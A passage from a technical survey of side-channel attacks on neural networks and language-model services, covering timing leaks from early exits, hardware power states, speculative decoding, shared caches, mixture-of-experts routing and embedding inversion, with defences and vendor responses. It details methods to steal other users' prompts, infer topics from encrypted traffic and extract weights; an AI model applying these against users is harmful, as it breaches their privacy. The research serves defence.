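The headline result comes from BlockDrop, a layer-skipping network, on the ten classes of everyday objects. In one cluster of response times, the attack model named the right class 98.94% of the time, 9.89 times the 10% expected from random guessing. That cluster held only 4.8% of the images. Over all images, the attack model was right 25.93% of the time, about 2.6 times as often as chance. Three ordinary networks that do the same work on every image gave the attacker almost no information. On the mole images, where guessing succeeds half the time, the attack model was right 47% to 50%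 of the time.

The medical results are more troubling because they affect more people. All four networks with early exits or larger sub-networks tended to answer quickly when a mole was benign. With one of them, RANet, the fastest cluster held 23% of the images, and the attack model was correct for 95% of them. In a clinic where 90% of moles are benign, a fast answer would raise the probability that a mole is benign to about 99%. The attack model was still 86% accurate in a cluster of similar size over a real network, with the server about 700 miles away and a typical round trip of 13 milliseconds.

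Making the exit rule stricter does not remove the leak. A strict threshold let very few images leave RANet early, but the attack model was right every time for those few, which made up 0.5% of the images. A loose threshold lowered the attack model's accuracy on its best cluster to 75% and made the network faster, but it also reduced the network's accuracy from 87% to 84%.

Several conditions favoured the attacker. The server handled requests one at a time, whereas a busy service often processes many together, which makes it harder to time any one of them. The attacker also knew exactly when the victim sent a request. The researchers averaged five timings of each image on the local network and ten over the internet, while a victim normally sends an image once.

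### Branches in library code

A network with a fixed path can also leak if the code for one of its operations takes different branches for different numbers. Max pooling, a common step in image classifiers, shrinks a grid of activations by keeping only the largest number in each small window. The CPU code for max pooling in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, went through each window and stored a new maximum whenever it found a larger number. It stored a value four times for the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, but only once for 4, 3, 2, 1. The number of stores therefore depended on the activations, which depend on the image.

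Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks*, timed a small ten-class classifier and could distinguish 43 of the 45 pairs of classes by their median running times. An attack model then predicted the class correctly 99.35% of the time. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit what a model retains about any one training example, but it doesn't remove the input-dependent branch that causes the timing differences. Training the classifier with it lowered the attack's accuracy only slightly, to 99.2%.

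This attack is weaker than its accuracy suggests. Each guess used 100 images of the same class, each timed 500 times, for a total of 50,000 runs. The timing was also measured inside the program that ran the neural network. The result therefore shows that running times differ between classes on average, but it gives little evidence about whether an outsider could classify a single photograph sent once. This is consistent with Akinsanya and Brennan's finding that ordinary neural networks leaked almost nothing over a network connection.

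Observers with far more control can extract the model itself. Some companies run private models inside an enclave, a protected area whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) attacked enclaves built with Intel's SGX. Their attacker has full administrator rights, as a dishonest cloud provider would, and can pause the enclave after every instruction and see which page of memory it touched, though not what the page contains.

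The weak point was the exponential function, which many activation functions call. Its code takes one branch for ordinary numbers and another for numbers too large or too small to handle. The attacker raises one input step by step until the enclave switches branches. At that moment the weighted sum inside the neuron equals a known threshold c:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n + b = c.

The attacker chose the inputs x, so only the weights w and the constant b are unknown. Repeating the search with other inputs gives more equations, and n + 1 suitable equations are enough to solve for w and b.

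On a network with 11 inputs, this method recovered all 1,200 parameters of the first layer. After a calibration step, about 20 runs per parameter, or 24,000 in total, brought the average error below 1%, although the largest single error was 4.5. In a second small network, the method recovered only partial information about the next layer. The attacker must be able to input arbitrary and sometimes enormous numbers, so a service that normalises its inputs would block the fastest version. Extending the method to a large language model would be much harder, because users supply tokens rather than arbitrary numbers and the model has billions of parameters.

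Spielman and colleagues also surveyed popular machine-learning libraries and found branches of this kind in several. In one library, the simplest activation function was safe with the default compiler settings but unsafe with optimisation switched off. Its safety was a side effect of optimising for speed, so a later update could remove it without anyone noticing.

### Hardware that saves energy

Code without branches can still leak if the processor works faster on some numbers than on others. AMX, the matrix multiplication unit in recent Intel server processors, appears to skip work on zeros. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) found that 1,000 AMX multiplications took an average of 54,005 processor cycles when the operands contained no zeros and 38,747 when they were all zero.

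In one timing attack, the attacker sent crafted inputs to a neural network on the same server and timed the replies. A non-zero input takes longer to process than a zero input only if the matching weight is also non-zero. The attacker sent random patterns of zeros, tallied which ones ran slowly, and in 50 minutes worked out which of 64 hidden weights were zero. The network had a single layer, and the attack did not recover the values of the non-zero weights.

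Zero-skipping becomes a privacy problem when a service adds private data to a request. A bank or hospital may accept only a customer number, look up that person's records, run a model on them, and return the answer. *FEATUREBLEED* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) showed that the hidden record affects how many activations are zero and therefore how long the reply takes. An attacker needs only an account and a way to time the replies to queries about someone else.

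Asher and colleagues used the attack to infer which of ten surgical procedures a patient had undergone. It was right about 61% of the time on Intel hardware and 70% on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor. For medical images with 11 possible labels, it was right 25% of the time. These figures are well above random guessing, but they don't show how much the timing added, because the attack model also received the non-private inputs and the service's answer, which can be informative in themselves. The networks were small, with at most about a million parameters. Energy measurements on the Intel chip support zero-skipping as the cause of the leak, while the evidence for the A100 is differences in timing.

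Powering down idle hardware can also leak information. AMX powers down in stages when idle, and waking it can take up to 20,000 cycles, or about 10 microseconds. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) uses this delay to spy on a network from another program on the same processor core. The spying program times a single AMX instruction, which finishes quickly if the victim used the unit recently and slowly if the unit had powered down.

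In one test, this revealed with 99.72% accuracy whether an image classifier had exited early. The early and full paths took essentially the same total time, so measuring total response time would not have revealed the exit. Kalyanapu and colleagues also used early exits to infer whether a sentence had been in a model's training data, since models tend to be more confident about examples they have seen. They were right 81% of the time, identifying 78% of the training sentences and wrongly flagging 16% of the others. The same delay revealed which of two unequal experts a router had chosen.

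### Speculative decoding

Language-model services give a network observer more to work with, because most of them send the reply in pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not when each packet arrives, and it adds only a fixed number of bytes:

size of encrypted packet = size of text + constant.

An internet provider, a compromised router or someone on the same wireless network can record both.

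Speculative decoding makes response timing depend on the content. A small model drafts several tokens, and a large model checks them. If the large model accepts them all, they come out almost at once. If it rejects the first, only one token comes out and the small model must draft again. Easy text, such as counting from 1 to 100, therefore arrives faster than a difficult program.

Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, tested whether commercial models write easy text faster than hard text. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote both at the same speed, but the April 2024 version wrote easy text twice as fast as hard text. They also tried to tell from encrypted traffic whether someone was asking for medical advice or help with programming. On open-source systems, they were right between 89.5% and 99.8% of the time after several turns of conversation.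 On the ChatGPT website, where they combined times with packet sizes, they were right about 80% of the time after one reply. They could also pick the language of a reply from ten candidates almost half the time.

These are narrow tests, since the observer already knew that the conversation was on one of two topics or in one of ten languages. The signatures can also go out of date. An attack trained on GPT-3.5 worked for about a month and then suddenly did no better than chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. Attacks on two Claude models remained effective throughout the month.

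Carlini and Nasr's attack on Claude 3 Opus at first had a success rate of 60% when choosing between two prompts. The server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, which broke the alignment between packets and tokens. But each token added about 150 bytes, so a packet's size revealed how many tokens it held. Once Carlini and Nasr used packet sizes to correct the alignment, the success rate rose to 100%.

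Response time can also leak information to an active attacker who can add text to the victim's prompt but sees only the timing of the reply. A company that builds an app on someone else's model might be in this position. The attacker adds a question that the large model can answer and the small one cannot, such as whether a secret number begins with 7. The small model always drafts "no". If the true answer is "yes", the large model rejects the draft, and the next token arrives late. The first wording of the question worked 56.2% of the time. After another language model rephrased it over ten rounds, the best wording worked 97.2% of the time. This test used open-source models. The attacker would have to repeat the attack for each possible digit.

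Packet sizes can reveal the same pattern without precise timing, because accepted tokens often travel together. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) considered a medical chatbot that receives one of 50 known questions. They recorded the packet sizes for each question in advance, then identified the question with 78% to 100% accuracy across four kinds of speculative decoding when the model was fairly predictable. When its replies were more random, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6%, still well above the 2% expected by chance. Accuracy fell to between 20% and 40% when the observer had only similar questions to train on, which is probably closer to the conditions of an attack on real patients.

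### Reply length and shared caches

An observer who sees only when a reply starts and ends can estimate how many tokens it contains, because each token takes roughly the same time. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes how Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie used this to infer the target language of a translation or the label that a model had assigned to a text. For example, if a model takes 20 milliseconds per token, translating a paragraph takes 2 seconds in a language that needs 100 tokens and 3 seconds in one that needs 150.

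Shared caches expose the prompt itself, because a server replies faster when it has already processed the same opening words. McDonald and Bar Or summarise work by Zheng and colleagues in which an attacker sends guesses and times the replies. A fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. The attacker needs only an account that shares a cache with the victim, and doesn't have to see the victim's traffic. Some services also reuse answers to questions with a similar meaning, so a fast reply can reveal the subject of the victim's prompt even if the attacker guesses the wrong wording.

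How much an attacker can learn depends on how finely the cache matches text. If it matches one digit at a time, an attacker can find a secret six-digit code in at most 6 × 10 = 60 guesses, because a slightly faster reply confirms each correct digit in turn. If the cache reuses only the whole code, the attacker may need a million guesses.

### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether a network observer could distinguish conversations on one sensitive topic from all others, using 28 commercial models. They chose the legality of money laundering as the target topic and wrote 100 versions of a question about it with a language model's help. They sent each version 100 times, adding random spaces to keep caching from affecting the results. For comparison, they also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes and arrival times of the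 encrypted packets and tested them on 20 versions of the question held out from training.

They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Packet sizes contributed most to these scores. For Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100% from sizes alone and 64% from times alone. Amazon's Nova Lite leaked the least, with a score of 71%.

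Conversations about money laundering would be much rarer in the traffic a surveillance agency monitors than in the test set. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to 10,000 background conversations for every target. For 17 models, they report 100% precision while catching 5% to 20% of the targets.

That projection is fragile. If a classifier catches a share r of the targets and wrongly flags a share f of the background, then

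precision = r / (r + 10,000 f).

Four of the models drop from 100% precision to 10.5% when the attacker wants to catch half the targets. A single false alarm among about 2,340 background conversations, a fifth of the collection, gives exactly that figure. If the attacker wanted to catch only 20% of the targets, one false alarm would reduce precision to 4.5%. When targets are rare, a test of this size cannot distinguish a detector whose alarms are always right from one whose alarms are mostly wrong. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading.

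The background questions were also unrelated to the target, so the test does not show whether a classifier could distinguish questions about money laundering from questions about tax law or banking. However, more training data steadily improved the attack on one model, and a real observer could collect far more than the test used and watch the same person over many conversations. There is strong evidence that the traffic leaks the topic, but much weaker evidence about how often an innocent person would be flagged.

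### What the defences leave and what they cost

The most reliable defence is to make what an attacker can observe the same for every input, either by running the same operations every time or by hiding the differences afterwards. Defences with lower overhead add noise or remove detail. The Whisper Leak scores in the table are areas under the precision–recall curve.

| Defence | Source | Leakage left | Cost |
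|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling with the same steps for every input | Shukla and colleagues | Correct guesses of the class fall from 99.35% to 12% (chance is 10%) | Two extra lines of code, no loss of model accuracy |
| Holding every reply until the worst-case time | Asher and colleagues | None in total time, in principle | 7.24% longer on average |
| Keeping AMX always awake | Kalyanapu and colleagues | No wake-up delay to observe | Up to 12% more power |
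| Sending one token every 80 milliseconds | Carlini and Nasr | None in the rhythm of the tokens, in principle | Under 10% more traffic, 4 to 13 milliseconds per token |
| Padding all packets to one size | Wei and colleagues | Accuracy reduced by 98% | 230 times as much data per packet |
| Padding packets by a random amount | Wei and colleagues | Accuracy reduced by 70% | Up to 8.7 times as much data per packet |
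| Padding each token by a random amount | McDonald and Bar Or | Score falls from 97.5% to 92.9% | Larger packets |
| Sending five tokens at a time | McDonald and Bar Or | Score falls from 98.2% to 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Adding fake packets | McDonald and Bar Or | Score falls from 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The last three rows come from versions of GPT-4o mini, on which the defences worked less well than on most models. Sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for the majority of the other models in the same test. But some services that already grouped tokens for other reasons were still vulnerable.

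Delaying every response to match the slowest adds little time when running times differ by a few per cent, as in the tests by Asher and colleagues. But in the earlier example of an early-exit network with exits at 1, 2 and 4 units, every user would wait 4 units instead of an average of 1.5. The server could handle other requests in the meantime, so the operator would still save computation, but users would lose the gain in speed. If the server filled the time with unnecessary work instead, the operator would lose the savings too. Kalyanapu and colleagues estimate that running all 16 of a model's experts to hide which 2 it uses could take up to eight times as long.

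A defence at one level can leave another exposed. Delaying replies hides the running time from customers, but a program on the same processor core can still detect whether the AMX unit was powered down. Sending tokens at a constant rate hides their timing, but the stream still stops when the reply ends, which reveals the reply's length unless the service keeps sending dummy packets.

Random delay is easy to add but gives little protection against anyone who can repeat a measurement. If the delay varies by about 50 milliseconds and the secret changes the response time by 5 milliseconds, averaging 100 measurements reduces the noise to about the size of the signal. Attackers who time their own queries, as in the attack on hidden records, can do this, but an eavesdropper who sees a victim's request only once cannot.

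The direct remedy for leaks through prompt caches is to give each customer a separate cache, so that one customer's guesses can't match another's cached text. The server must then recompute prompt openings that several customers have in common, though an operator can still share the cache for a fixed set of instructions that contains nothing about any user.

Providers have mostly adopted the measures with lower overhead. After Weiss and colleagues showed that packet sizes reveal the length of each token, the internet company Cloudflare began adding random-length text to each token in 2024. McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers whose models they had tested in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding, which McDonald and Bar Or think probably removes the practical risk from current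 techniques. By November 2025, several other providers had declined to act and some had not replied.

Fixes in frameworks, firmware and hardware have been slower. Meta, which developed PyTorch, acknowledged the pooling branch as a valid issue in February 2022 but judged it too minor for a reward. In June 2024, Lenovo released firmware that blocks the most serious forms of the attack on sleeping AMX units. Intel and NVIDIA confirmed Asher and colleagues' findings on zero-skipping but said they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks, and recommended that customers defend themselves in software.

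## Routing in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router chooses experts from the content of each token's vector, so anyone who learns which experts ran learns something about the text. In some designs the choice also depends on other users' text, because a server processes many requests together and each expert can take only a limited number of tokens at once.

### From a vector to a choice of experts

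Let h be a token's hidden vector as it reaches a layer with n experts, E₁ to E_n, and let W be the router's weight matrix. The layer computes

z = Wh, which gives one score per expert,

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

S = the k experts with the largest p_i,

y = h + Σ_{i in S} g_i E_i(h), where g_i = p_i / Σ_{j in S} p_j.

The second line, a softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives essentially this rule for Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, three families of open-weight models. Some models leave out the rescaling in the last line or add experts that run for every token.

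Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token, and a token's scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Experts 1 and 2 run, rescaling raises their weights to 0.73 and 0.27, and the token leaves the layer as h + 0.73 E₁(h) + 0.27 E₂(h). The next layer has its own router and repeats the process with the new vector. Attention has already mixed in information from earlier words, so the same word can go to different experts in different sentences. The choice can also change abruptly. If expert 3's score rose from 0.99 to 1.01, it would replace expert 2 entirely.

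### When experts have limited room

Graphics processors are most efficient when they handle many tokens at once, so a server combines requests from several users into a batch. With B requests of T tokens each, an expert receives kBT/n tokens on average. Actual loads are uneven. He, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Aware Inference*, found that the busiest expert in OLMoE, a small open research model, received more than seven times the average. To keep one expert from holding up the rest, designers can set a limit called expert capacity,

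capacity = C × kBT/n,

where C is the amount of slack. Tokens over the limit usually skip the expert, and their vectors go on to the next layer without its contribution.

This limit makes one user's result depend on another's request. Suppose two users send two tokens each, all four tokens score highest on expert 1, and each expert has room for two tokens. If the software fills places in batch order, the first user's tokens take both places and the second user's tokens cannot use expert 1. In a network without experts, sharing a batch changes the result only through rounding.

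Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, used this dependence to attack a modified version of Mixtral. The victim's prompt, a request for 1 + 1, came last in a batch of eight, and the attacker controlled the other seven prompts. Each expert had room for 38 of the batch's 96 tokens, and the average load was 24. The attacker changed words at random and kept the changes that made the right answer less likely. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert and pushed out the only victim token routed to it, and the model's most likely answer had changed from "2" to "1".

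The effect was fragile. The correct answer had started with a probability of only 26%, compared with about 20% for the wrong one. The same seven prompts also changed the answer to one of two other sums. The attack failed when the victim's prompt came first in the batch, or when each expert had room for at least half of the batch. Hayes and colleagues call it a proof of concept in a toy setting, and say it is unclear whether such attacks are a practical risk to deployed models.

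### Recovering another user's prompt

If other people's tokens can change a result, the change can also reveal what those tokens were. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, demonstrated this with a design called expert-choice routing, which reverses the selection. Each expert takes the K tokens in the batch with the highest probabilities for it, where

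K = γBT/n

and γ is the average number of experts per token. Every expert then has exactly the same amount of work, but a token's place depends on the whole batch.

The leak comes from how the software breaks ties between tokens competing for an expert's last place. The token with the higher score gets the place regardless of its position in the batch, but if the scores are identical, the software takes whichever token comes first. Two tokens have identical scores when they are the same token after the same preceding text. An attacker who knows the beginning of a secret message can therefore submit that beginning with a guess at the next token, then run the batch again with the two messages in the opposite order. If the order changes how the model processes the guess, the guess was right. The attacker repeats this for each token of the message.

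The attacker sees only the model's output for their own message, and needs a local copy of the model to work out which experts produced it. That copy does most of the work. For a message of M tokens and a vocabulary of V possible tokens, the number of queries to the target grows as VM². The number of local runs grows as

2^(DN) × VM²,

where D is the number of layers and N the number of experts in each. The test used only the first two layers of Mixtral, which already gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible combinations of experts for each guess. All 32 layers would give 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

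Yona and colleagues recovered 4,833 of 4,838 tokens (99.9%) from secret messages, using about 100 queries to the target per token. The messages were the 1,000 most common English words, spelled out one character at a time, so each token had only 27 possible values (26 letters and a space). Trying all 32,000 tokens in Mixtral's vocabulary would take roughly 1,200 times as many queries, although a language model could suggest which tokens to try first. The researchers also replaced Mixtral's router with an expert-choice router and rounded some of its numbers to make ties more common. Their attacker could choose each message's position in the batch and have the victim's message processed repeatedly.

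Yona and colleagues consider the full attack infeasible against real systems at present. A simpler version, which only checks whether the victim sent a particular message, needs two queries. That would be enough for an attacker with a short list of likely prompts, but the attacker would still need control over the batch.

### Designs that remove the shared limit

Both attacks require tokens to compete for limited expert capacity. Top-k routing without a capacity limit, called dropless routing, removes this competition and so prevents both attacks. Mixtral uses dropless routing by default, and Hayes et al. confirmed that their attack fails on it. He et al. report that current models often use dropless routing at inference, even if they were trained with a capacity limit.

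With dropless routing, one user's requests can still delay another's. When the experts are on separate processors, the whole batch waits for the busiest processor. In the worst case, the router sends every token in the batch to the same k of the n experts, and each of those experts receives n/k times the average load. That is 4 times for Mixtral and 16 times for a Qwen3 model that uses 8 of 128 experts. *RepetitionCurse* (2025) presents an attack that uses this imbalance to slow other users' requests.

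Engineers also have reasons to bring shared limits back. He et al. restored a capacity limit to OLMoE, which made its expert layers 30% faster and reduced performance by 0.9%. They recommend dropping the tokens with the lowest router scores instead of those that come last in the batch. With C = 2, accuracy across eight benchmarks averaged 64.0% under that rule, the same as with no limit, compared with 60.8% when the last tokens were dropped. Dropping by score also stops an attacker from gaining an advantage through batch order. But tokens from another input can still take a place by scoring higher, so the results still depend on the batch.

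Oncescu and colleagues introduced a different kind of dependence between requests. When a model writes text one token at a time, much of the delay comes from loading experts' weights from memory. A batch of 16 tokens in the Qwen3 model above needs about 82 different experts on average. Their method guarantees each token its few highest-scoring experts, then adds others only if another token in the batch already needs them. This reduced the time spent in the expert layers by 39% in one model and 15% in a larger one, without a statistically significant loss of accuracy. It also lets the text of one request influence which extra experts another request uses. Yona and colleagues expect any routing rule that makes requests depend on each other to be open to similar attacks, though they tested only one such rule.

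A small dependence on the batch may also remain in ordinary models. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one fixed prompt batched with different sets of other prompts produced four distinct answers from a mixture-of-experts model and two from a model without experts. A repeat of the test produced two and one, respectively. Nobody was trying to steer the answers, and the results are weak evidence of a difference between the two designs.

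### Expert choices as a record of the text

Removing the shared limit stops users from affecting each other's experts, but the choice of experts still depends on the text. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b chooses 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. One layer allows 35,960 combinations, or 15.1 bits of information, so the choices across all layers could carry up to 363 bits per token. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, counted how often each combination occurs and lowered that ceiling to 206 bits. This is still far more than the 17.6 bits needed to identify one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088. However, choices in different layers carry much of the same information, so the ceiling does not prove that anyone can recover the text.

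Nuriyev and Kulp ran 100 million tokens of web text through the model in pieces of 32 tokens and recorded which experts it chose, but not the router's scores or the order of the chosen experts. A small network that decoded each token separately identified the right token 63.1% of the time. A transformer that read the choices for all 32 tokens together was right 91.2% of the time on new text. The surrounding tokens help because a choice of experts that fits several words may fit only one of them in context.

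At 91.2% accuracy, a 32-token passage contains about three wrong tokens on average. A reader could usually still follow the passage, but a password with one wrong character would not work. The test also favoured the decoder, which had the routing choices from every layer and had trained on the same model and the same kind of text. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test decoders on other models or establish how well the method works on passages of hundreds or thousands of tokens.

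### Who can observe the choices

Anyone who runs part of the model can record its expert choices directly. In distributed inference, machines owned by different people may each host some layers or experts, and a dishonest host can log what reaches its machine. Within a data centre, someone who can tell which processor is busy may be able to infer which experts are running. The operator's logs also contain expert choices, which engineers record to find faults, balance loads and audit safety.

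An outsider has to infer the choices from hardware. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, did this with a program running on the same machine as the model. They distinguish two kinds of record. While the model reads a prompt, it groups the tokens by expert, so an observer learns only how many tokens each expert received. This is the expert load,

L_i = Σ_t S_(i,t),

where S_(i,t) is 1 if expert i processed token t and 0 otherwise. While the model writes its reply, it handles one token at a time, and the observer can learn the exact set of experts for each token. This is the expert sequence.

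Expert load alone can reveal a great deal about a prompt. One experiment used it to identify which of 116 illnesses a short health record mentioned, where chance accuracy is 0.9%. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small model with 64 experts per layer, accuracy was 99.9% with true expert loads and a known template, and 56.5% with free-form text. A model with only four experts per layer leaked much less, with accuracies of 47.3% for the known template and 9.5% for free-form text. Routing reveals more about the prompt when a layer is split into many specialised experts.

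Ding and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct whole replies from expert sequences, and it got 93.6% of tokens correct on one dataset. Many of the wrong tokens were close to the originals, such as "home" for "house", but one reconstruction changed the date of an invention from 1999 to 1989. A decoder trained on medical text recovered 91.5% of the tokens in medical replies, compared with 79% for one trained on general text and 76% for one trained on financial text.

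These figures assume the attacker knows exactly which experts the model chose. Ding and colleagues also inferred the choices from traces left in processor caches and memory, and in a graphics processor's performance counters and address-translation cache. From these traces, they still identified the illness in templated records 99.8% of the time. They recovered 92.8% of reply tokens when the model ran on an ordinary processor and 82.5% on a graphics processor.

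These attacks required access that is hard to get on a well-run service. The spying program had to share a software library with the victim and, depending on the method, either run on the same processor core or have access to the performance counters. Other activity on the machine also made the expert sequence harder to recover. With three competing workloads, the share of experts identified correctly fell from 99.2% to 81.4% on the CPU and from 94.3% to 68.3% on the GPU. The power-saving delay that Kalyanapu and colleagues measured is even more limited. It distinguished two experts perfectly when one had at least eight more layers than the other, but worked less well for more similar experts, and experts within a layer are normally the same size.

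Logs of expert usage can also expose a model's training data. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that a company had fine-tuned, or trained further, on its own documents, and tested whether an outsider could tell if a given document was among them. When the attack was allowed to wrongly flag 1% of other documents, the model's output probabilities alone revealed between 67% and 94% of the training documents. Adding expert-usage logs raised that share by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points. Freezing the router during fine-tuning did not help, because the other weights had changed the hidden vectors that the router takes as input.

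### What noise and padding prevent

Attacks on shared batches require precise control over which token gets the last place in an expert's buffer, so random changes disrupt them. Hayes and colleagues found that their search for an attack failed when they shuffled the batch or sampled experts in proportion to their routing probabilities. They do not regard either measure as a guarantee, since a better search might succeed.

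Noise is less effective at hiding text. Nuriyev and Kulp replaced a growing share of the recorded choices with random experts, and found that the decoder became less accurate but could still recover some text. Each token leaves a choice in every layer, so the decoder can compensate for some wrong entries. Tan and colleagues instead blurred the logs and measured their correlation with the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. Their results appear below with those of *CipherGenome* (Yang and Liu, 2026), which tests padding for a genetic model whose experts run on rented servers. Encryption hides the DNA sequence from the servers, but not the number of tokens sent to each expert. From those counts, a simple classifier identified which of 16 kinds of organism the DNA came from with 54.9% accuracy, against 6.25% by chance.

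| Defence | Source | Leakage before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate noise in the logs | Tan and colleagues | Extra documents detected fall from 8.4 to 5.6 points | Correlation with the true log falls to 0.92 |
| Strong noise in the logs | Tan and colleagues | From 8.4 to 1.6 points | Correlation falls to 0.59 |
| Dummy tokens that bring every expert in a layer up to the busiest one's count | Yang and Liu | Organism identified 8.9% of the time, down from 54.9% | 1.38 times as many token slots |
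| Padding that hides the counts completely | Yang and Liu | None through the counts | 2.71 times the cost |

Padding suits this case because the servers need only enough room for the tokens. But an engineer looking for an overloaded expert needs the true counts, and Tan and colleagues found no setting that removed the extra leak and kept the log accurate. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend a simpler approach, which is to protect expert choices as carefully as the text and not export or log them per token unless the same rules cover both.

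### Keeping safety training independent of the route

A model's refusal of harmful requests can depend on a small set of experts, so researchers have begun to design safety training that still works when the routing changes. This dependence may vary between models. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* found that Mixtral spreads both kinds of prompt across many of its 256 experts, with only modest differences between the two kinds. But it averaged over only ten prompts of each kind, and a second measure, of how strongly each expert affects the output, was concentrated in far fewer experts.

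Ordinary safety training can make a model's refusals depend more on which experts the router chooses. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this training sometimes teaches the router to send harmful requests to experts that already refuse them, and leaves the other experts uncorrected. Tests of the finished model then overstate its safety. The paper's method holds the router fixed while it retrains the experts most involved in unsafe answers. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to treat disguised harmful requests like plain ones. On three models, the method blocked nearly all the single-message attacks tested and preserved general ability.

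Another approach is to apply safety training to shared experts, which process every token regardless of how the router assigns the others. Many recent models have shared experts, including DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.5 and Llama 4. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) trained small additions to them, equal to 0.06% to 0.25% of each model's parameters. This reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 60% and lowered average performance on five benchmarks by at most 1.4%. Combined with a defence that protects the router, it reduced the success rate to 4.8%, less than a fifth of the rate with the router defence alone. The method cannot be applied unmodified to models without shared experts, such as Mixtral.

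## Recovering the input from hidden vectors

Nuriyev and Kulp rebuilt most of a text from a model's expert choices, which carry much less information than the hidden vectors they are computed from. A program trained on examples can often turn the vectors themselves back into the words that produced them, so a user's text isn't private just because the vectors are hard for an auditor to interpret.

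### Turning an embedding back into text

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage. Embedding models give passages with similar meanings nearby vectors, so a search engine can find relevant documents by comparing vectors. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, considered an attacker who has obtained one embedding e but not the text behind it, and who can send other texts to the same embedding model. If φ(x) is the embedding of text x, the attacker wants the x that maximises

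cos(φ(x), e),

where cos is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Nobody can try every possible text, so their method, Vec2Text, learns to guess and correct:

1. Embed millions of public passages to get pairs of text and vector. In 2023, five million passages cost about $35.
2. Train a decoder on the pairs to write a text when given a vector.
3. Give the decoder the stolen vector e, and take its output x̂ as a first guess.
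4. Embed the guess and compute the difference e − φ(x̂).
5. Give a second network, the corrector, both vectors, their difference and the guess. It writes a better guess, which goes back to step 4.

In one example, the hidden text gave the birth date and birthplace of a German glass artist. The first guess had the right name but the wrong day, year and town, and its similarity was 0.85. The second guess corrected the year, the third corrected the day and town, and the fourth added a missing comma and reached a similarity of 1.00.

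The first guess was never exactly right for 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open embedding model. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly. Keeping several candidate texts in each round, and continuing with those closest to the target, raised this to 92%. Exact recovery rates were lower for OpenAI's embedding model of the time, at 60.9% for passages of up to 32 tokens and 8% for passages averaging 81 tokens.

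An imperfect reconstruction can still expose the most sensitive details. Morris and colleagues tested reconstruction on hospital notes cut to 32 tokens, with fictitious names replacing the patients' real ones. They recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the method to two newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. It recovered 24.5% of general instructions exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 18.5% from Mistral's mistral-embed. For health-related instructions, the rates were 47.4% and 31.6%. These results don't show that newer models are safer, even though the rates are well below 92%. The attack used at most five rounds of correction and kept only one candidate, and under the same settings it recovered only 11.1% of general instructions from GTR-base. Guessing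 may also explain some of the success on health-related instructions, since many of them use stock phrases and the test had no comparison decoder that worked without the vector.

Hiding which embedding model is used offers limited protection because many companies use the same few services. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two attacks that need less preparation. ALGEN trains its decoder on the attacker's own embedding model, then uses a few leaked vectors to learn a linear map from the victim's vectors to the attacker's. Zero2Text needs no leaked vectors for training, but it must query the victim's embedding model.

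### Why different prompts give different vectors

These attacks show that recovery often works in practice. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. With probability one, a language model is injective, meaning that any two different prompts produce different hidden vectors at the last token.

The proof takes two prompts s and s′ and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights θ:

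h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

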